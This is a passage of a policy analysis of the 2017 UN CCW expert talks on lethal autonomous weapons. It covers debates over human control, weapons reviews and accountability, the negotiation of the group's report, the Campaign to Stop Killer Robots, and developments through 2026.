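Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur used the example of proportionality, the IHL rule that weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. He said the rule applies to autonomous weapons, but someone has to judge what is proportionate, and that takes values and an understanding of human dignity as well as a procedure. He could accept autonomous systems confined to a fixed space and to actions that responsible authorities had specified. He thought machines that reprogram themselves were beyond meaningful human control.

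Lucas Bento, a lawyer, thought that a future system might comply with law and ethics, and that programmed ethics might even correct some human failings. He still wanted a weapon to report its errors to an operator and prompt the operator to take over.

France's and Lambert's positions were closer than they sounded, because if proportionality requires human judgement, existing law already limits how much a commander may leave to a machine, even without a new rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took roughly this view. In its statement, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it argued that combatants' duties under international humanitarian law require a minimum of human control, and that machine learning in targeting would raise fundamental legal concerns to the extent that its results were unpredictable. But it also asked states to work out the limits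 together, because the general rules do not specify them.

### Why weapons reviews might disagree

Governments that opposed new law mostly relied on national weapons reviews to find those limits. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and Pakistan thought reviews necessary but insufficient, and critics complained of national bias and secrecy. Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross accepted that existing law was sufficient as a starting point and that each state must check its own weapons. But she objected that reviewers had no common standard for deciding how predictable an autonomous weapon needed to be. One state might then develop a weapon with minimal limits while another restricted it, each believing it had applied the same law. Lawand wanted states to share what they learned from reviews, as far as secrecy allowed, and to discuss standards of predictability.

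Russia replied that reviews were useful because their wording was general, and that a special approach to one kind of weapon could "shatter" their universality. This is a fair objection to a separate review procedure for LAWS, but it applies less to Lawand's proposal, since states could agree on how to measure predictability and apply the measure to any weapon. Argentina later suggested using national procedures to draw up a list of minimum common elements, which could become the basis for a treaty.

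At a Red Cross conference seven years later, Conroy (2024) ranked strengthening existing mechanisms, including Article 36 reviews, as the easiest of several measures to achieve. That makes strengthening reviews a sensible place to begin, but it does not address Lawand's point about inconsistency.

### Who answers for unlawful harm

Costa Rica saw no clear chain of responsibility for crimes committed with autonomous weapons. South Africa expected the chain of command to become harder to trace, and Panama feared that crimes would go unpunished. Their worry is known as the accountability gap. A court cannot punish a machine, and each person involved might say that they did not choose the victim or foresee the attack.

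Brown rejected the idea of an accountability gap. He said the law already holds people to account when they misuse equipment or make bad choices, and only a change in the law could create a gap. He and Korpela placed responsibility on the commander. Shim would also have included designers and operators. Xavier Oberson of the University of Geneva noted that a weapon has no legal personality, so prosecutors would have to define a "chain of liability" from production to use. In Teicher's summary of the reply, people still develop, acquire and decide to deploy these weapons, and can be held liable for doing so.

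That reply works well for a commander who uses a weapon recklessly. It is weaker if a commander properly uses a weapon that has passed its review and it kills civilians through a fault nobody foresaw. The victims could have a claim against the state, which would remain responsible for deploying the weapon, but criminal courts generally look for intent or culpable disregard of a risk and might find no individual guilty of either. Ordinary weapons also fail in this way, so the strength of the objection depends on whether autonomy makes such failures more common, which is again a question about predictability.

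### The final panel and complaints about the format

Friday's cross-cutting panel included technical standards bodies, IBM and three research institutes. According to Evans, it discussed building ethics into design and whether engineers could remotely repair a security flaw found in a deployed weapon, would have to recall the weapon, or could rely on a fail-safe. The UN summary also advised states to treat autonomy as a property of particular functions and not to focus only on full autonomy. This advice was close to the Red Cross approach and contrary to Bezombes's recommendation.

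Few of the panellists were women, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017). Acheson called the imbalance unfortunate, and on the Thursday Canada asked states to consider how many women experts sat on panels and delegations.

Other critics objected to the panels themselves. Human Rights Watch (2017) told the session that expert groups like this one existed for deliberation between governments, "not government Q and As with academics and outside experts". Twelve states, including Austria, Brazil and Switzerland, wanted to move from expert panels to policy. Uganda asked why states were not listening to the panellists, who in its view had given enough information to justify a ban.

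The panels exposed one weak argument that diplomats might otherwise have left unchallenged, Russia's claim that deployment of autonomous weapons was far off. They were less useful on how much human control is enough, the question that most divided the states. Sharkey complained that nobody had mentioned 30 years of research on how people supervise computers.

### The technical predictions since 2017

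A single general-purpose AI model can now write software, interpret images and work on mathematical problems, so Marcus's observation that each successful system learned only one task no longer holds. This weakens any argument against autonomous weapons that depends on AI staying narrow, but it does not show that a weapon could judge proportionality in battle. On deployment, events have supported the panellists' view over Russia's. Drones in the war in Ukraine have completed the last part of an attack without an operator's guidance, although usually after a person had chosen the target. Boden's prediction about ethical robots extends to 2067, and better performance alone would not disprove it.

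## The final report, the Campaign's verdict and what followed

On the afternoon of Thursday 16 November, with one panel still to come, Gill gave delegations a first draft of the group's report. He issued a second draft on Friday, and the states adopted the final version that evening. Reaching Critical Will lists the chair's summary of the discussions separately from the conclusions and recommendations, which needed the consent of every state in the room. The summary, Annex II, is Gill's own account of the debate.

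Mexico and Pakistan had asked on the Thursday for wording to make clear that the summary came from the chair alone. Gill wanted states to read the summary before deciding. A week later, the CCW parties "noted" the group's report but "welcomed" its conclusions and recommendations, according to the UN's final report of their annual meeting.

Because no state had to endorse the summary, Gill could describe disagreements in it. According to Davis and Verbruggen, he attributed the failure to agree on a working definition to a dispute over its scope. States differed over whether it should include weapons already in service, cover defensive as well as offensive systems, or separate fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. He also regretted that 18 months had passed without a formal discussion.

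### The clause on humanitarian law

China asked the group to delete the draft paragraph on international humanitarian law (IHL). According to Acheson's report on the Thursday, China saw no consensus on the wording and argued that IHL might rule the weapons out. China apparently worried that saying IHL applied to LAWS would imply that armies could use them lawfully. Switzerland replied that the paragraph did not legitimise any weapon and that deleting it would raise doubts about whether IHL covered some weapons at all. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands and New Zealand also wanted to keep the original.

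China then offered two replacement sentences. Under the first, the potential development and use of such weapons "should fully comply with IHL". New Zealand preferred the original, but said that if the group used China's version, "should" had to become "must". "Should" could make an existing legal duty look like a recommendation. Under China's second sentence, the international community should "look further into the sufficiency of existing IHL". The United States called that focus premature.

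The second sentence would have helped the states that wanted a treaty, since it recorded doubt about whether existing law was enough. Yet Brazil, Chile and Mexico, which all supported a ban, defended the original paragraph. This did little to weaken their case for a ban, because a state can accept that existing law applies without accepting that it is sufficient.

The group concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including the potential development and use of LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* (2017). Brazil and Egypt objected to the word "potential" because the group might need to consider some existing systems, while Russia objected to removing it. Gill said that without the word the text would imply that states had already deployed LAWS, a question he was trying to avoid.

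### From "pathways" to "options"

The draft provision on future work referred to possible "pathways". Switzerland pointed to the strong support for moving forward and wanted to add that these were pathways for "addressing the challenges posed by LAWS" in accordance with the CCW's principles and purposes. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and New Zealand supported the addition. Egypt asked to replace "pathways" with "options", the word in the group's mandate.

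The final version, which Wareham quotes, contains both changes. It proposes discussing "possible options" for addressing humanitarian and international security challenges, "without prejudging policy outcomes and taking into account past, present and future proposals". The mention of proposals partly met a request from Egypt, France and Italy for the report to welcome the working papers more actively. Gill had not wanted to refer to specific documents.

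Unlike "option", "pathway" suggests progress towards a destination, but Egypt wanted a ban and so had no obvious reason to slow the talks. It also asked for the mandate's phrasing elsewhere in the draft. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had itself asked states in October to agree on "options", as its *Outreach at the UN in New York* shows. The promise not to prejudge policy outcomes limited the clause more than the choice of word did. It let the Non-Aligned Movement keep pressing for a treaty and the United States keep opposing one, but it gave the 2018 talks no direction.

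### The other conclusions

The group concluded that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon system in armed conflict. This wording is close to a sentence the Netherlands had proposed as more precise than the draft. China had wanted to change "used" to "misused" in the same paragraph, which could have excluded cases where a properly used weapon kills civilians through an unforeseen fault. Switzerland called the original wording essential. Brazil objected to the phrase "human involvement" because it might prejudge the choice between rival terms for human control. Gill answered that he had avoided all the proposed terms for that reason.

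The group also agreed that its work should not hamper civilian research on intelligent autonomous systems, or access to them. France had thought the right to peaceful uses too obvious to mention. Brazil, which supported a ban on the weapons, wanted to keep the reference, evidently to protect its civilian industry.

Two drafts also said that civilian industry was driving the technology, but the states that disagreed got the claim removed, Acheson reports. Egypt had argued on the Thursday that armed forces were driving it as well. Egypt was right, since several governments at the session had military programmes of their own. Acheson saw the claim as an attempt to conceal the arms industry's part.

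China wanted to delete the paragraph on human-machine interaction, arguing that so much detail would prejudge later discussion. France suggested cutting its last two sentences or moving them to the chair's summary. Austria, Brazil and Ireland opposed the move, which would have turned an agreed conclusion into a remark by the chair. The group agreed that it needed to further assess human-machine interaction in the development, deployment and use of the technology. That made the subject a priority for 2018 but set no minimum level of human control.

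The group's two other priorities for 2018 were the possible options and the "characterization" of the systems under discussion, meaning a description of their main features. France had questioned the draft's phrase about characterising the systems "under consideration" and preferred to speak of emerging technology. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand defended the phrase, and it stayed in the adopted text.

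China also objected that the draft listed non-governmental organisations and universities as participants, and wanted them described as observers. Gill replied that the list followed past practice, and most of the states that spoke agreed with him.

### What the conclusions left out

Brazil asked for the report to say that a clear majority of states supported a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The draft omitted this, and Brazil named it as one of two missing elements, along with the proposed political declaration. The agreed conclusions included neither. Any state that opposed a treaty could block a sentence that might later be used to argue for one.

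Several states had wanted the report to say more. Ireland wanted a strong reference to a working definition and to a detailed study of what LAWS would have to do to comply with IHL. The Netherlands wanted the report to mention concrete steps. Pakistan worried that the conclusions covered only some of the questions that the 2016 experts had listed for the group. In Acheson's paraphrase, Gill replied that the group was not renegotiating its mandate, "just rolling it over". Russia called the draft well balanced and advised delegations not to pick it apart.

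Teicher observed that the group had discussed only physical weapons and ignored autonomous weapons that exist purely in cyberspace. He thought these might do as much damage as robots and spread more easily to armed groups.

The final report's only firm recommendation was to hold ten more days of talks in 2018 under the existing mandate. SIPRI judged that the session had made no substantive decisions. That is accurate on policy, although the sentence on international humanitarian law reappeared in later texts.

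### The Campaign in Geneva

The Campaign had begun its public work a week before the session. On 6 November, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics published letters asking the Australian and Canadian governments to support a ban. More than 120 experts signed the letter to Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull, and more than 135 signed the one to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Belgian scientists followed with their own letter on 6 December.

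The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) said in its statement to the session that it was not trying to stifle innovation in artificial intelligence. The letters supported this point because their signatories worked in the field that critics said a ban would harm. The signatories' expertise gave more weight to their view of what the technology could do than to their view of whether a treaty would work. Neither letter changed its government's position that week. Australia said on the Thursday that a ban was premature, and Canada did not join the states calling for one.

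Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented both letters at the Campaign's side event on Monday 13 November. Stuart Russell then showed *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, had produced the film and released it on the eve of the session. In it, swarms of small drones find people by facial recognition and kill them with explosive charges, without human guidance. Other speakers presented research on European governments' positions and on how weapons reviews might assess human control. Ara Marcen Naval of Amnesty International spoke about human rights and the likelihood that police forces would use such weapons.

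The film attracted coverage around the world and, in Teicher's view, set the tone of the public debate. Inside the UN, he noted, delegations were still debating the basics. One of those debates was over how to define the weapons. The film's fictional drones need only match a face and detonate a charge, so they would fall outside the British definition, which illustrates the case against defining the weapons so narrowly.

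### Measuring the result

Wareham lists three aims that the Campaign had set for the November meetings.

| What the Campaign wanted | What the states agreed |
|---|---|
| At least four weeks of talks in 2018, some of them in the first half of the year | Ten days in all, with the first five eventually set for April |
| The full list of topics from 2016, and a commitment by states to identify options for action, including the outcome they preferred | The same mandate, and a discussion of "possible options" with no duty to name a preferred one |
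| Acceptance by all participating states that autonomy in critical functions needs international regulation, and a clear position from each on a ban | No joint statement on regulation, though three more states called for a ban |

Wareham called the outcome on meeting time a mixed success. Few states had argued for more than two weeks, mainly because of the cost. Switzerland, Ireland, New Zealand and Latvia called two weeks the minimum, and the British, Canadian and Polish delegations also supported that length. Only Sierra Leone asked whether it was enough. The states did grant the smaller request the Campaign was making by 17 November, which the statement quoted by Common Dreams (2017) gives as at least two separate meetings in 2018, one of them in the first half of the year.

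She counted the aim on topics and options as achieved because the mandate stayed the same. That is generous, since the Campaign had also wanted states to commit to identifying a preferred outcome, and the conclusions expressly left the outcome open. On regulation, she claimed success "to a certain extent", citing the new supporters of a ban and the Non-Aligned Movement's call for a treaty. But the aim had been acceptance by all participants, and Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed discussing even politically binding measures.

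The Campaign's public verdict was harsher than this scorecard. It called the continuing process "unambitious" and criticised states for only renewing the old mandate. This was in some tension with its own request that they keep the mandate's list of topics, but its real complaint was that they had added no goal. It wanted a formal negotiating mandate by the end of 2018 and, by the end of 2019, a protocol that would stop states from developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch complained that governments were moving too slowly, Common Dreams reported.

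The timetable showed the Campaign's urgency but was unrealistic under the consensus rule, because states that had just refused a non-binding declaration would have had to accept treaty negotiations within about a year. Wareham cited the blinding laser protocol as proof that CCW expert groups can lead to treaties, but a ban on autonomy would be much harder to define than one on blinding lasers.

The Campaign also called 2017 a "lost year" for diplomacy on the subject. The complaint about time was fair, since Gill himself regretted the 18-month gap. But the phrase described governments' views less well, because the Non-Aligned Movement had taken a new position and Russia and the United States had submitted their first working papers.

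When most states complained on the Friday that the draft lacked ambition and urgency, Gill said that from a national perspective he shared their disappointment. He argued that the result could sharpen the focus of the next year's talks, when states could discuss policy directions. His argument had some basis, because the conclusions reduced a very long agenda to three priorities, but this could not make the opponents of new rules more willing to negotiate them.

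### The UN process after November 2017

The CCW parties considered the recommendation at their annual meeting the following week. Before they decided, the British organisation Article 36 (2017) urged them to confirm the mandate and meet early in 2018. None of the 21 states that commented on Gill's report opposed the plan. On 24 November the parties approved ten days of talks and kept Gill as chair. A footnote made the schedule depend on the CCW's finances, much as China had suggested during the drafting.

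In late December, after the Campaign's criticism, four of the officials responsible for CCW meetings in 2018 announced that the first session would move from April to February. On 11 January, Gill restored the original April date after checking the availability of rooms and money.

Wareham reports that 84 countries attended the April 2018 session. At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The parties did not agree to the proposal that year. At their annual meeting in November, they cut the 2019 talks from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence, according to SIPRI.

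According to UNODA, the states agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the CCW parties endorsed all eleven that November. The text reproduced by SIPRI repeats the 2017 conclusion that IHL applies fully, along with the assurance about civilian technology. The principle added in 2019 concerns human-machine interaction. The principles guide the group's work and do not ban any weapon, so the CCW still had no treaty on LAWS at the end of 2019, the Campaign's deadline for a new protocol.

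In 2023 the CCW parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument, preferably before the end of 2025, ahead of the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. They did not decide in advance whether the instrument would be binding. According to Digital Watch, by 2024 the group was working on a "rolling text", a draft revised as negotiations proceed. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), dated 18 December, states that IHL "applies fully to the development and use of LAWS". That sentence no longer includes the word "potential", which Russia had defended in 2017. The draft adds that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and it would prohibit some uses of LAWS in all circumstances.

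In 2017 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to work out limits on autonomy together. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) went further and made an urgent call for new binding rules. It warned of a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and of risks from drone swarms and AI in targeting.
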